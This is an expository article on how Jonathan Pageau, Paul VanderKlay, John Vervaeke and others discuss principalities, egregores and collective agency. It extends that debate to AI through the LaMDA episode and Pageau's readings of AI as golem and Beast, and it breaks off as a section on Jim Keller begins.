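# Paul VanderKlay and Jonathan Pageau on AI, principalities and collective spirits

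## Who VanderKlay and Pageau are, and what they mean by beings above the human

Paul VanderKlay and Jonathan Pageau are Christian commentators who have talked on YouTube since the late 2010s about whether anything above the individual human can act as an agent. Their examples are a city, a nation, a company, a basketball team and a social network. Each consists of people and their equipment, yet each seems to pursue aims, defend itself and outlast its members. The New Testament speaks of "principalities and powers", and later Christian tradition made principalities a rank of angels. Pageau thinks the word still describes how the world works, and that a modern person can see this without picturing visitors from another dimension. VanderKlay has welcomed much of this account but has pressed Pageau on what kind of agent he means.

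### The two men and their circle

VanderKlay is a minister in Sacramento, California, in the Christian Reformed Church, a North American denomination with Dutch Calvinist roots. His father and grandfather were ministers too. His channel developed around Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist whose lectures on the Bible found a huge secular audience. For a time, VanderKlay posted almost every day. He noticed that Peterson, whose Christian confession he called complicated at best, was moving people whom conventional apologists had failed to reach. As a Calvinist, he saw this as God's work.

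Pageau is a French Canadian carver of Orthodox icons who was raised evangelical and later became Orthodox. He edits the *Orthodox Arts Journal* and runs The Symbolic World, a website, podcast and video channel about the patterns he finds in scripture, ritual and popular culture. The Orthodox priest Andrew Stephen Damick interviewed him in *The Inevitability of Re-enchantment* (2021), when the channel had passed 90,000 subscribers, many of them not Christians. Pageau told Damick that he had heard Peterson on the radio before Peterson was famous and had contacted him. He compared Peterson to Cyrus, the Persian king who sent the Jews home to rebuild their temple although he did not worship their God.

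The third regular participant is John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. He is not a Christian, and has said he is betting on something like a Zen Neoplatonism, but he credits VanderKlay and Pageau with making him welcome. The people around the three call their network of channels, meetups and conferences "this little corner of the internet".

### An early conversation about angels and demons

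VanderKlay invited Pageau onto his channel after the public debates between Peterson and the atheist author Sam Harris, which began in Vancouver in June 2018. He had by then heard the first half-hour of the first debate, so the conversation most likely dates from the late summer or autumn of that year. VanderKlay asked most of the questions. He said their audience tends to assume that if God is not an object, then God does not exist, and he had watched Pageau use principalities to get around that assumption.

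Pageau answered as an icon carver. Christian mystics such as Dionysius the Areopagite held that God is beyond every image and word, but also fills everything and holds it together. Traditional icons reflect both claims by showing Christ but representing the Father only with a hand or an empty circle. Pageau thinks modern sceptics keep only the first claim, and so conclude that every order we find in the world is arbitrary.

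His case for angels starts lower down, inside a single person. Each of us contains several part-personalities with aims of their own, and they cooperate more or less well. A personality, for Pageau, just is a coherent pattern that shows a purpose. If small patterns can combine into a person, he sees nothing strange in persons combining into something larger. Demons fit the same scheme. They are principalities that have broken away from the larger order, and they pull a person or a city apart. A smoker who settles on three cigarettes a day is bargaining with one. A city can have one too, and here Pageau told a story about New York under Mayor Rudolph Giuliani, where everybody jaywalked although nobody had agreed to. Giuliani saw a lack of social cohesion behind the habit and went after the jaywalkers, which Pageau called an exorcism. (He told it from memory, as a parable. It is no evidence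 about policing.)

VanderKlay liked the example but explained why it would not satisfy everyone. He had been distinguishing two aspects of God in the Peterson debates. One is the God of patterns that govern how people live, and he thought a secular biologist like Bret Weinstein could accept both that God and the jaywalking demon. The other is a God with a will and the power to act on it, which Harris had in mind when he asked about a deity who forbids masturbation. VanderKlay's own comparison was marriage, which isn't a physical thing but governs behaviour, shapes children for generations and can feel as though it had a will. Unlike marriages, however, angels and demons have names, and the Bible treats them as centres of agency. He suspected that this was what spooked the atheists, because people can bear a tsunami more easily as an impersonal force than as something a conscious being willed.

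Pageau did not accept the gap. He replied that agency is the capacity to act from within oneself rather than being pushed by outside circumstances. By that definition, he argued, a craving has agency because it knows what it wants, and a city has agency too. In his view, someone who writes a letter of complaint to the city is asking a higher being for something, which is all that "pray" originally meant, rather than addressing a particular clerk, and the city may answer.

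If that definition counts any self-maintaining pattern as an agent, then marriages and cravings are agents too, and VanderKlay's contrast becomes weaker. It still doesn't answer Harris's question, because he was asking about a God who knows and judges, and a pattern could persist for centuries without doing either.

Some of the remaining differences were denominational. VanderKlay expected Protestants to object to praying to anyone but God. Pageau suggested that people who ask God for petty favours are often addressing something lower without knowing it. When VanderKlay distinguished God from everything that is not God, Pageau added the Orthodox distinction between God's essence, which no creature shares, and God's energies, in which every creature can take part. Both men wanted to keep the distinction between God and creation. For Pageau, it is what makes even the humblest thing good, and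 he contrasted it with Gnostic and Hindu schemes in which the world flows out of God and gets worse the further down it goes.

VanderKlay had also noticed that Pageau's video on principalities seemed to be building towards St Paul's phrase "in Christ" but stopped short of it. Pageau said he had done this on purpose, because preachers had overused the phrase and he preferred to let viewers take the last step themselves. VanderKlay spoke warmly of the motive but was more guarded about the angels. He said near the end that he hadn't fully digested where Pageau was going or how he himself felt about it.

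### How the model works

Pageau has never written his view up as a system. In 2022, during an argument about the occult word "egregore", two contributors to his website, Townhead and Florence, pieced together the fullest outline of it from his videos. They observe that he sometimes describes higher beings as the ranks of angels in Christian tradition and sometimes as principles that unify parts into wholes, and that he hardly separates the two. Such a principle gives the parts an identity and a purpose.

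Pageau says that a principle needs something to act through and that people supply it, which he calls giving body. He has described sports teams, corporations, cities and remote-controlled robots as such bodies, and later asked about artificial intelligence in the same terms. Each joins people to things people have made. Pageau's circle calls the made things "garments of skin", after the clothing that God gives Adam and Eve in Genesis 3 before sending them out of the garden. They use the phrase for technology of every kind, and as a warning. Pageau told Damick about a flood that had driven him from his house. People had built dykes to hold back the water and then built homes behind them, and each time they extended the protection, they made the eventual failure worse.

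Scientists often speak of emergence, in which a higher-level whole arises from the interaction of its parts, as a flock does from birds that each follow their neighbours. Pageau accepts that this happens but, unlike most secular writers on the subject, denies that it ever happens alone. He thinks every whole also needs emanation, a shaping from above by a principle that does not depend on the parts. He argues by analogy that a human being is more than something that emerges from cells and atoms, so a city is more than something that emerges from humans. A materialist will reject the premise about human beings, and then the analogy gives no independent support. Pageau's use of "emanation" here differs from the doctrine he criticised in 2018, since he does not think that a thing is less good because it is lower down.

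Pageau says the principles come from the Logos, the divine Word that the Gospel of John identifies with Christ. In his view, every identity has its source there, and lower identities fit inside higher ones. His model for all embodiment is the church, whose baptised members form one body with Christ as its head.

But some collectives do harm, and if all principles come from Christ, it is hard to see what organises an army of conquest. Townhead and Florence find Pageau's answer in his reading of the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text in which rebel angels mate with women, teach human beings technical arts and father giants who devour the earth. Pageau reads the giants as a pattern for large human systems such as corporations, armies and the internet. On this reading, such a system embodies a fallen angel to the extent that it works against God. God made that angel good, and it existed before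 the system did, so the account does not require a separate source of evil.

### A city, from the mayor down

Pageau's favourite example is the city, which illustrates most of his model. A city's parts are its residents, along with its streets, walls and offices, which belong to the garments of skin. The mayor heads the city and acts as a principality for those below, so that many people can carry out one will. Rules bind the officials, who in Pageau's words are "not acting just as Joe and Jane" when they do the city's work. A reply to a complaint therefore comes from the city, even though, as he put it to Damick, Joe at the counter typed it. Pageau compares the police, who deal with residents who break the rules, to the body's way of healing itself. When he says that New York has an angel, he means that the city has a character that people take on when they live there.

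In The Symbolic World's *The Priority of Mind*, a 2022 conversation with the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup, Pageau described the medieval village with a church at its centre, where no other building could be taller than the steeple. Villagers married and baptised their children in the church and turned towards it to pray when the bells rang. In his account, this shared attention held the village together. He contrasted it with the modern suburb, where houses, highways and malls have no centre, neighbours do not know each other and many people despair.

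A lawyer or sociologist would accept much of this. Cities do sign contracts, answer letters and outlast all their officials. The dispute is over whether anything besides the people, rules and habits is acting, and the example can't settle it because the letter would read the same either way.

It is also unclear how independent of us Pageau takes his angels to be. At a conference in Thunder Bay, Ontario, Vervaeke asked him whether angels could exist without human beings. Nobody recorded the exchange, but VanderKlay reported it on his channel, and a viewer asked Pageau to explain. In *Can Angels Exist Outside of Humanity?*, Pageau called it the wrong question, like asking whether you exist without your body. He said a person may exist eternally in the mind of God but has substance only in a body, and human beings are the body of the principalities, so angels cannot exist without us. In another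 sense they do precede us, because they act on us from beyond any individual, much as a person outlasts the particular cells in their body. This is more complicated than the outline by Townhead and Florence, in which the angels simply exist before us.

### Vervaeke and Kastrup on whether anyone is home

Vervaeke and Pageau recorded two talks that tried to put these ideas into the language of cognitive science. Pageau (2023) describes the first, in *Collective Intelligence*, as connecting the two vocabularies by way of collective attention and leading to the question of whether angels exist. He describes the sequel, in *Angels in Scientific Terms* (Pageau, 2023), as being about the agency, intelligence and consciousness of what he calls interpersonal beings. Both talks are older than these postings. Collective intelligence is a coordinated group's ability to notice, remember and solve things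 that no member could manage alone, and in these terms an angel is the intelligence of the group as a whole.

This report relies mainly on Pageau for how far Vervaeke accepts the idea. In The Symbolic World's *The Fall Into Meta Consciousness*, his second conversation with Kastrup, Pageau reports that Vervaeke will grant such groups agency but not consciousness. As Pageau understands it, Vervaeke's reason is that the dense, fast connections in a brain can give rise to a conscious state, while a city relies on slower connections such as letters, emails and talk. Pageau warned that he might have Vervaeke wrong, and said that he himself had no trouble with the idea of a slower consciousness. Writers on his website were less comfortable with the idea. A follow-up essay on The Symbolic World accepts that there is something it is like to be a hammerhead shark, but asks whether the same is true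 of London or Sony.

Kastrup, who heads the Essentia Foundation and holds doctorates in philosophy and computer engineering, made that question the centre of his objection. He argues that reality is fundamentally a single mind that has split into many, much as a patient with dissociative identity disorder seems to be several people. Although he is not a materialist, he asked in the 2022 conversation whether the "mind of China" was only a way of speaking about how Chinese citizens interact. Pageau replied that the same doubt would reduce Pageau himself to particles and thoughts. He said that the angel of China asks the Chinese to attend to it, and that their attention gives it a body. In Pageau's account, the angel exists eternally in the mind of God and unfolds in its own time and place, as any creature does.

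Kastrup objected that nations and tables have no clear boundaries. He asked whether China includes Tibet, Hong Kong and Macau, and whether the number of angels depends on the answer. He also asked whether, if a table has a mind, a leg gains one when somebody pulls it off and loses it when somebody nails it back on. People draw these boundaries for convenience, and having a word for something is not evidence that it has an inner life. In the second conversation, he argued that living things are different because their boundaries don't depend on where people choose to draw them. For example, he feels a needle in his arm but not one in his chair.

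Pageau thought China passed a version of this test. It does nothing when foreigners carry off its rubbish, but if they take land it sends soldiers, as a body sends antibodies. He saw a dispute over territory as a conflict between identities, in which one tries to absorb another that resists. Kastrup answered that an army and an immune system are alike only at a very abstract level. He said his own street had a neighbourhood watch and asked whether the street had an angel. Pageau said he didn't know, and that he was still trying to work out such questions. When he appealed to the joy of a basketball team moving as one body, Kastrup pointed to the Game of Life, a computer grid in which a few simple rules produce shapes that seem to be alive.

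Kastrup has the stronger argument about consciousness in this exchange. China responds when its borders are violated, but a burglar alarm also responds to intruders, so a response alone doesn't show that China is conscious. Kastrup conceded that he could not disprove a higher mind, but he saw no reason to infer one. His argument doesn't affect Pageau's weaker claim that groups steer their members in ways no member chose.

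The two ended closer on demons than they began. Kastrup said that any attentive adult knows demons are real, addiction being the plain case, but not in the literal sense that his own would still exist if he did not. Pageau objected that he could read a fifth-century Church Father and get help because both had fought the same demon, so it must be something that crosses from person to person. Kastrup agreed, adding that demons are outside "me" if the word means his ego, but inside the one subjectivity that he believes all minds share. He also called it a virtual certainty that semi-autonomous psychic complexes exist which human senses never evolved to detect, and said that such things can grip a whole country. Pageau's example shows less than that, since two people can suffer the same illness, and one can learn from the other's cure, without a single agent visiting both.

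Pageau returned to the angel of China in *There Are Infinite Angels*, with Townhead and Florence. He no longer thought the right question was whether the angel came before China or would outlive it. In his view, groups of people have different degrees of being, from something as stable as the Roman Empire to coffee with two friends, and the angel of China exists to the extent that it exists in Christ. He was wary of cataloguing such beings because pagans, he said, ended up with separate gods for the door, its handle, its hinge and the hinge's pin.

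## The 2022 dispute over the word "egregore"

Late in 2021, people with no theological interest in collective spirits were using the idea to try to explain quarrels on social media. They borrowed the word "egregore" from occultists, who use it for a spirit that a group of people brings into being. VanderKlay made a video about this. Pageau dismissed the word on Twitter, and Townhead and Florence, two writers on his website, decided to examine whether he was right.

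### Campbell, Hall and VanderKlay's video

BJ Campbell is a civil engineer and hydrologist, according to The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast that has featured him. He writes a blog called Handwaving Freakoutery, or HWFO. In HWFO's *Memespace Egregores and Google Maps*, he says that he makes maps for a living, yet more than a year after moving house he knew only four or five of the nearby street names because he relied on his phone to navigate. He concluded that he had outsourced part of his thinking to it, and that other people had outsourced much more, including their morals.

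Campbell compares a culture to a road atlas for behaviour, with pages supplied by sources such as the Bible, the Boy Scout Handbook and Disney films. The atlas used to change slowly. Social media now revises it as fast as Google revises its maps, but Google uses data about real roads. Because outrage earns money, it fills people's feeds, and those who think alike form entrenched camps. Campbell's "egregore" is the bundle of beliefs that forms in such a camp and uses its members to spread itself. "The Pope does not control Christianity, it controls him," he writes. He has never practised the occult, which he considers either a waste of time or infinitely dangerous, but he suspects that everyone on social media now practises it without knowing.

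The street names show that people stop remembering what their phones store for them, but not that they have handed over their consciences. People took their morals from families, churches and newspapers long before smartphones, as Campbell's own atlas implies. He adds that the changes are fast and that nobody in particular seems to decide on them.

The word reached a larger audience in December 2021, when David Fuller interviewed Campbell for Rebel Wisdom's *Covid the Sensemaking Crisis*. Jordan Hall, a technology entrepreneur who moves in the same circles, was already using it more loosely. Townhead and Florence report that Hall calls all the ancient gods egregores and imagines them filling a space that money, power and other social arrangements open up. By then the word was used for both gods such as Zeus and Twitter pile-ons, and its limits had become unclear.

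In January 2022, VanderKlay posted a video titled "Secularists Discover Spiritual Forces Behind Social Media and the Culture War". The next month, The Belfast Podcast's *Egregor Sons of God and the Spirits of the Age* (2022) responded to a VanderKlay video about the Campbell interview, almost certainly this one, and connected Campbell's egregores with the "sons of God" in Genesis. VanderKlay's title implies that secular people have discovered something Christians already knew about, but it doesn't commit him to Campbell's view that the group creates the spirit.

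### From the Watchers to group minds

The Greek word *egregoros* means someone who is awake. Mathiesen, in *Watching Creation*, explains that in the Greek Book of Enoch it refers to the Watchers, angels who guard creation without sleeping. Two hundred of them fell, and many others still keep watch. The book names twenty chiefs among the fallen and lists the skills they taught humankind. Nothing in it suggests that human beings made the Watchers.

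Townhead and Florence begin the occult part of the story with John Dee and Edward Kelley, two Englishmen who tried to contact angels in the late sixteenth century. They hoped, among other things, to recover the Book of Enoch, which was then lost in western Europe, and one of the angels promised them the text. When the book did arrive two centuries later, occultists attached its vocabulary to things they were already doing. The French occultist Éliphas Lévi was using "egregore" by 1868. (A later esotericist, René Guénon, complained that Lévi derived it from the Latin *grex*, a flock. The etymology is wrong, but it suits a group spirit very well.)

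At first, an egregore was a servant that members of an occult group concentrated on together, and it was meant to carry out their will. In the twentieth century, writers extended the word to nationalism, Nazism and communism, which no occult group had deliberately conjured up. The most influential of these writers was Valentin Tomberg, a Christian esotericist who published *Meditations on the Tarot* anonymously. The psychologist Richard Beck quotes him at length in Experimental Theology's *Enchantment, Emergence, and Egregores* (2025). Tomberg read the first line of the *Communist Manifesto*, about a spectre haunting Europe, as announcing the birth of an egregore. He thought all egregores were bad, though he knew that other occultists believed in good ones.

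### Pageau's objection and a missing paragraph

Pageau objected to the modern sense of "egregore", in which a group mind is only the sum of people's interactions. He argued that this explains a higher being entirely by its parts, and he denied that any whole exists that way. In their first essay, Townhead and Florence mostly agreed. Christian tradition already has angels and fallen angels, and they could not see why it needed a third kind of being, one made by humans.

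Their main discovery concerned a quotation that Tomberg had used to support his view. It came from Alexandra David-Neel, a traveller who had trained in Tibetan Buddhism. A lama told her that the creations of our minds may, like children, separate their lives from ours and escape our control. Mark Stavish, an occultist who wrote a book on egregores in 2018, restored a paragraph that Tomberg had left out. In it, the lama says that no fish will come near someone who lives on dry ground away from a river, but if that person digs a pond and cuts a channel to the river, fish will swim in. Townhead and Florence took the fish to be spirits that already existed and the digging to be what Pageau calls giving body, which would make an egregore a Watcher again.

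This remark and the line about children of the mind come from the same speech by one lama, as one traveller remembered it. Stavish also quotes David-Neel's report that, according to Tibetan occultists, gods have acquired a kind of real existence from the thoughts of millions of worshippers. Townhead and Florence admit that the Tibetans might insist on a human origin. They have shown that Tomberg quoted selectively, but they haven't settled where such beings come from. They conclude that Pageau was right to be sceptical, and that the word might still be a useful reminder of the human part in the process.

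### New York, London and Mammon

The second essay is more critical of Pageau, though Townhead and Florence share his cosmology. They began with the word "being". In an animal, whatever holds the parts together is also a single point of awareness. A city pursues goals and acts as a unit, so they were willing to grant it intelligence and agency, but they could find no sign of an experience that joins the spirit to its body. They asked whether "the lights come on for Mammon" in the New York Stock Exchange. (Mammon is the New Testament's name for wealth as a master who competes with God.) If the exchange has no experience of its own, they doubted that it should be called a being, since it might be only a body that a being uses.

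They thought it more sensible to call Mammon one of several influences on the New York exchange than to treat the two as identical, as Pageau's way of talking often does. The London Stock Exchange has just as good a claim to be Mammon. The two exchanges might be arms of one body, but arms coordinate, and the exchanges have separate names and rules and sometimes work against each other.

This raised the harder question of what makes the exchange one thing if several spirits are at work in it. Either a spirit for that particular exchange existed before anyone traded a share, which they found far-fetched, or the spirits involved combined to form a new one. In the second case, a whole has arisen from its parts in heaven, although the point of Pageau's model was that this cannot happen by itself on earth. They said they had "just transferred it from the material to the spiritual".

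A story from Stavish made them more confident that a spirit and its body are different things. The founder of an occult school claimed to be in contact with a group of directing spirits whose membership changed every few years while the school carried on. He was mentally ill, and his senior students, fearing for the school, eventually trained themselves to contact the spirits without him, but the school collapsed anyway. The story is evidence about spirits only if you believe in them, but the same logic applies to any board of directors. If the members change and the institution continues, the institution isn't identical with any of them.

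### Headless structures

Their solution was to propose that some collectives, which they called headless structures, have no single spiritual being in charge. Spirits may still be involved, even a great many, but they are mixed up together.

Social networks were their best example. The software limits how people can post, and algorithms influence what they see. The users form cliques and enforce norms that nobody wrote down. Often no one can identify a human leader, and the users are not calling on any particular god either. Townhead and Florence quoted Damick, who had said on his podcast that worship requires attention but that attention is not enough. He distinguished contemplating an image of a false god from putting food in front of it and then eating some. His co-host, Stephen De Young, saw more of a continuum. If Damick is right, a person can argue on Twitter all day without worshipping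 anyone in particular, and the network's unity is mostly a name that people have given it. Townhead and Florence compared such structures to the Tower of Babel, which did not last.

They suggested reserving "egregore" for the darker headless structures. This is a strange choice, because a headless structure is one where you can't name the spirit responsible, and the fallen Watchers in Enoch have named chiefs. Townhead and Florence liked the word because it directs attention past the structure to the Watchers who may be involved. But Florence told Pageau in conversation that he had no stake in the dispute and didn't think the term was necessary.

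### Pageau tries the idea on Vervaeke and Hall

Pageau first tried out the criticism on Vervaeke and Hall, in a talk preserved in Petersonsphere's machine-made transcript, *What Are Egregores?*. He contrasted a ship, whose crew work towards one end under a captain, with the crowd in Tiananmen Square. He said a leader would appear there and people would follow for an hour, until someone else shouted from another direction. He thought the crowd had a kind of agency, perhaps a demonic kind.

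Vervaeke disagreed, comparing the crowd to a tornado, which organises itself but will move onto terrain that destroys it. He argued that an agent must be autopoietic, meaning that it organises itself to seek out and protect the conditions it needs to survive. A bureaucracy meets this requirement, sometimes horribly well, and he called it a hyper-agent. He was content for people to use "egregore" for tornado-like social phenomena, provided they did not regard them as agents.

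Pageau then brought up addiction, which sustains itself very effectively and can kill the person who has it. Vervaeke, who had coined the term "parasitic processing" for this with a colleague, said that one of its defining features is that it destroys agency, so he put it below the line as well. Pageau had attributed agency to cravings in 2018, so he and Vervaeke were using the word "agency" differently.

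Hall thought a mob feeds on a broken community much as bacteria and scavengers live off what a dead rabbit had stored up. But he warned that, because each person in a mob can think, an observer may credit the mob with thinking that only its members are doing. The same warning applies to much of Campbell's theory, since every post that enforces an online moral code comes from a person who meant something by it.

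### Aligned, parasitic and headless

Pageau (2023), in *Egregores, AI and the Golem*, credits the two essays with prompting his conversation with their authors. The date belongs to the web page, and the recording is probably from June 2022. By then he had a reply, which the transcript on Petersonsphere preserves. He sorted collective beings into three groups:

- An aligned being accepts its place inside higher ones. Pageau's example is someone who honours parents and king and also worships Christ, so that all the loyalties fit together.
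- A parasitic being exists for itself and drains the larger whole it belongs to, like an official who runs a department for private benefit.
- A headless being has no settled purpose, or only an approximate one, and various intelligences colonise it. Pageau compared it to a person who wants to do so many things that he does none of them.

He thought this fitted Christian teaching perfectly. He paraphrased Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, as saying that whatever thinks it has being of its own is really non-being, since true being is rooted in God. Anything that turns away from God will therefore look parasitic or headless. Pageau added that this is why artists painted demons as hybrids, part fish and part man, with a tail.

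The three labels describe tendencies, and one group can show more than one of them. When a guest asked about the principality of The Symbolic World, Pageau said he hoped it was being gathered into Christ. But to the extent that the project sought attention for its own sake, he said, "it has an egregore aspect." He had accepted the word for things that have lost their alignment, but not the idea that a group can produce a spirit from below.

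Pageau's classification doesn't help much in deciding whether groups are aware, because he sorts beings by what they serve, and an aligned city could be as unconscious as a headless one. If groups ever share an experience, it may be more likely to happen in ritual than in finance. The Intrinsic Perspective's *The Planetary Egregore Passes You* mentions the Balinese trance dancers whom Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead filmed in the 1930s pressing knives against their own bodies, seemingly unharmed. Traders on an exchange aren't synchronised in anything like the way these dancers were. Even among the dancers, it is only imaginable that the group felt something no individual did.

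Pageau's account explains the two exchanges better, though he did not discuss London directly. He said that Facebook *serves* Mammon. If the New York and London exchanges also serve Mammon, they can be rivals, as two employees of one firm can, and nobody needs to claim that either is Mammon. But this concedes what Townhead and Florence were asking for, and it doesn't explain what makes each exchange a being in its own right.

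It also changed how they described Facebook, their main example. Townhead asked about the fixed, "crystallized" structure of networks and corporations, which he thought the three groups left out. Pageau answered that such systems become rigid because they are parasitic, pursuing a lower good as if it were sufficient, with side effects that appear later. Facebook had seemed headless, but he was now describing it as a parasite, which has a definite aim. Each description may be true of a different part of Facebook, since the company has owners and a business plan, while its users' feuds often have neither. Pageau also pointed out that a group of people sat down and programmed Facebook, so it did not simply emerge, and for that reason he came to think "golem" was a better word.

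On the third problem, Pageau rejected the terms of the question. One of the essayists had suggested that Facebook must have some guardian angel at its foundation, although that angel is clearly not what makes it Facebook. Pageau replied that all principles are ultimately one in Christ and unfold from there in no definite number. If he is right, no new spirit has to form when a stock exchange opens. But the same could be said of any system people have ever built, and it doesn't explain why they ended up with Instagram and not something else.

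The headless crowd is still awkward for him because, on his own account, it acts on its members although no clear purpose governs it from above. He can say, as Gregory does, that such a crowd hardly exists, but a mob can still kill someone, so something that hardly exists can evidently have serious effects.

### Angels, egregores and the Son of Man

The listener who asked Pageau about VanderKlay's report from Thunder Bay wanted to know whether "angels, egregores" can exist without human beings. The listener understood Pageau to have told Vervaeke that all the world exists through the Son of Man, which sounded rather like the Hindu idea that the world is God's dream. In the transcript on Petersonsphere, Pageau gave a theological reason in addition to his comparison with a person and their body. He said Christians believe that the Word who created the world is Jesus Christ, a man born into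 it, so humanity in some sense comes before creation. He admitted that this breaks normal causality and that he could not make it completely logical.

Pageau answered about angels and did not address the listener's other word. He said that angels also reflect human aspirations and exist to serve humanity, and he recalled an old story in which the rebel angels fell because they refused to bow to Adam. This brings him closer to the egregore theorists than his first dismissal suggested, since both now say that human striving and the higher being shape each other. Pageau still insists that the striving has its source in Christ, while Campbell makes no equivalent claim.

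### Walter Wink and Richard Beck

The American biblical scholar Walter Wink had worked out another option decades earlier. He thought modern people could no longer picture spirits above the earth, so he described the principalities and powers as the inner side of institutions. The Book of Revelation contains letters to the angels of seven churches, and Wink took each angel to be the actual spirituality of its congregation. In passages Beck quotes in Experimental Theology, Wink says that the angel and the people come into being together and that neither can exist without the other.

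Wink's view easily accounts for the stock exchanges. Each has its own inner spirit, which began with the exchange and will end with it. This means that new spirits arise, which Wink never denied. Pageau could not adopt this view without giving up the Watchers, who fell before there were any corporations whose inner spirits they could be. He would also have to give up the angel that exists eternally in the mind of God. Wink's view is no more help than Pageau's in deciding whether an exchange feels anything.

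Beck discovered the word "egregore" while reading Tomberg and noticed how much the idea resembled Wink's powers. He distinguishes the two by origin. Wink's angel appears spontaneously when a group forms, while in at least some versions of the egregore, occultists summon or create it deliberately. Beck also quotes the lawyer and theologian William Stringfellow, whose list of principalities is nearly as broad as Hall's and includes the Pentagon, Harvard, the Olympics, patriotism and the family.

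Beck's model, which he first developed for Christians who doubted the devil, relies on emergence. In Experimental Theology, he describes an ant colony in which no ant has the plan, yet the pattern directs the ants and outlives them. A group can likewise generate a spirit that then "possesses" its members. This answers part of Pageau's objection, since something that arises from its parts can still govern them. But Pageau wants a principle that never depended on the parts, and Beck says an egregore cannot do anything beyond the potential of its group.

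Beck acknowledges that calling the egregore a conscious entity, as occultists do, is a much stronger claim. His other illustration is a cloud, which forms from water molecules and then throws them around in thunderstorms and hurricanes. Vervaeke had used a similar example to make the opposite point, that a tornado drives everything inside it but is still not an agent.

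## Pageau's readings of AI as golem and Beast, 2022 to 2024

In June 2022, soon after a news story about a supposedly conscious machine, Pageau told Townhead and Florence that "golem" suited Facebook better than "egregore", and suggested that it might suit artificial intelligence too. This was five months before ChatGPT's release, when most people had never used a language model.

### LaMDA and the owl

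The story concerned LaMDA, a system Google used for building chatbots. Like other language models, it had learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that an engineer named Blake Lemoine had been testing LaMDA for hate speech and came to believe that it was a person. Lemoine was ordained as a mystic Christian priest and had studied the occult. He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and then tried to prove it by experiment. Two Google managers examined his evidence and dismissed it. The company put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later fired him.

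In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) published the conversation that he thought made the case for LaMDA's sentience. He and a colleague had combined several sessions and edited some of their own questions, but none of LaMDA's replies. The colleague asked for a fable with animals about LaMDA's own life. In it, a wise old owl defends the forest against a monster with human skin that is trying to eat the other animals. When Lemoine later asked for a self-portrait, the reply described a glowing orb of energy.

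Pageau found this frightening whether or not anything in the machine had meant it. In Petersonsphere's transcript, he connects the monster with the idea that too many people are destroying the world, which he thought the model had picked up from us. One fable is weak evidence for that reading. The colleague had asked for the animals, and when he asked what the monster stood for, the answer was "all the difficulties that come along in life". But Pageau's general point doesn't depend on this fable, since a model trained on human writing can reproduce resentments that nobody meant to put there.

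He thought it was unclear whether a system like LaMDA had a place in the real hierarchy of beings or was only a projection of our collective will, and he did not say that it was conscious. Tiku's own session with LaMDA favours projection. When she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, the reply was no. Lemoine told her this was because she had never treated it like one, and the dialogue became fluent once she followed his advice on phrasing. If LaMDA's answers depend this much on what the questioner expects, they are poor evidence that it is a person.

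### Why a golem

Townhead asked whether "golem" might be the better word. Pageau, who had already mentioned the golem in passing, agreed, since a golem too is built on purpose. In the legend, a rabbi in Prague uses practical Kabbalah, the magical branch of Jewish mysticism, to make a protector for the city. The golem gets out of control, and the rabbi has to remove the divine name that animates it. One of Pageau's guests added that a manufactured protector takes the place of the guardian angel God has already assigned.

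Pageau admitted that Christian tradition has no golem, but he saw a parallel in the demonology of the late Middle Ages and Renaissance. Its practitioners, many of whom would have called themselves Christians, believed they could capture a principality and make it their servant. Pageau thought everybody does this a little whenever they notice a pattern and use it to extend their reach.

The legend suits his model of higher beings, in which humans provide a body and something else moves it, because the rabbi shapes the clay but does not create the power in the name. It suits Facebook better than AI, though, because programmers wrote Facebook's rules, whereas a neural network acquires its abilities in training and its builders can't simply inspect it to see what they are. Lemoine ran into this problem when he told LaMDA that if any of its billions of internal numbers corresponded to feelings,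 nobody knew how to find them. So AI does resemble an egregore in part, because nobody planned its behaviour in detail, even though people set out to build it.

### The image that speaks

One guest thought the affair resembled a scene in the Book of Revelation in which a second beast persuades people to make an image of the first, then gives the image breath so that it can speak and they will worship it. The guest took this as a warning to anyone who hopes to breathe life into a thing as God does.

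Pageau was more interested in who was speaking through the image. It speaks only because something behind it makes it speak, and he concluded that the real power would belong to "whoever or whatever" controlled AI. The phrase covers both a company and a spirit, but a company's control is easier to verify. Google decided who could use LaMDA and could cut off Lemoine's access in a day, whatever he believed about LaMDA's rights.

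Townhead then asked whether the Watchers in the Book of Enoch had come down because humans called them. Pageau said you can read the story in both directions. In Genesis, Cain's descendants develop the crafts. He thought they wanted power to protect themselves as their world fell apart, so they looked to higher patterns and tried to turn them into weapons. Enoch tells the story from above, with angels descending and taking human women almost by force. Pageau called the exchange a perverse version of the Song of Songs, the biblical poem in which two lovers call to each other.

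He thought AI repeated this. In his view, people want efficiency, so they build a more and more capable body for some pattern to enter, while imagining it ruling over them. He found it almost comic that most reasonable people would admit the danger, yet it "doesn't seem to be stopping us".

### Two predictions

One guest maintained that an AI would always be a puppet and that, however realistic it became, people would be able to sense something was off, as they can when software has corrected a singer's voice too perfectly. The other guest expected machine writing to become indistinguishable from a person's. He noticed that people were already calling AI conscious while it was still mediocre, and he hoped this premature belief might be a weakness in AI's development.

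The second guest was right about writing. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then say which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, people picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Some people may still be good at telling the difference, and five minutes is short, but the claim that anybody will always be able to tell is false.

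Pageau predicted that people might deify the oddity of an almost human voice. "What if that oddity, they deify that oddity," he said. He thought such a voice could produce a counterfeit of the sacred, which people experience as something not quite of their world that draws them towards it. One guest doubted that engineers would make such a thing on purpose, because they want predictable products, but he allowed that it might happen by accident.

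There is some evidence that people attribute minds to chatbots, and less that they find them holy. According to a caption later added to Prater (2022), *Google's AI chatbot*, many others have become convinced since Lemoine that chatbots are conscious, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has warned about this. By early 2024 Vervaeke was saying that cults had begun to form around AI, although he named none. Lemoine doesn't fit the prediction very well. He was won over by how human LaMDA seemed, and in his last message to colleagues he called it "a sweet kid" and asked them to look after it. He treated it as a child to protect rather than something to worship.

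### Jim Keller's side

Pageau next argued about AI with Jim Keller, who had designed processors at Apple and AMD and was then at Tenstorrent, a company making chips for AI. The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast released their conversation, *AI*, on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out.

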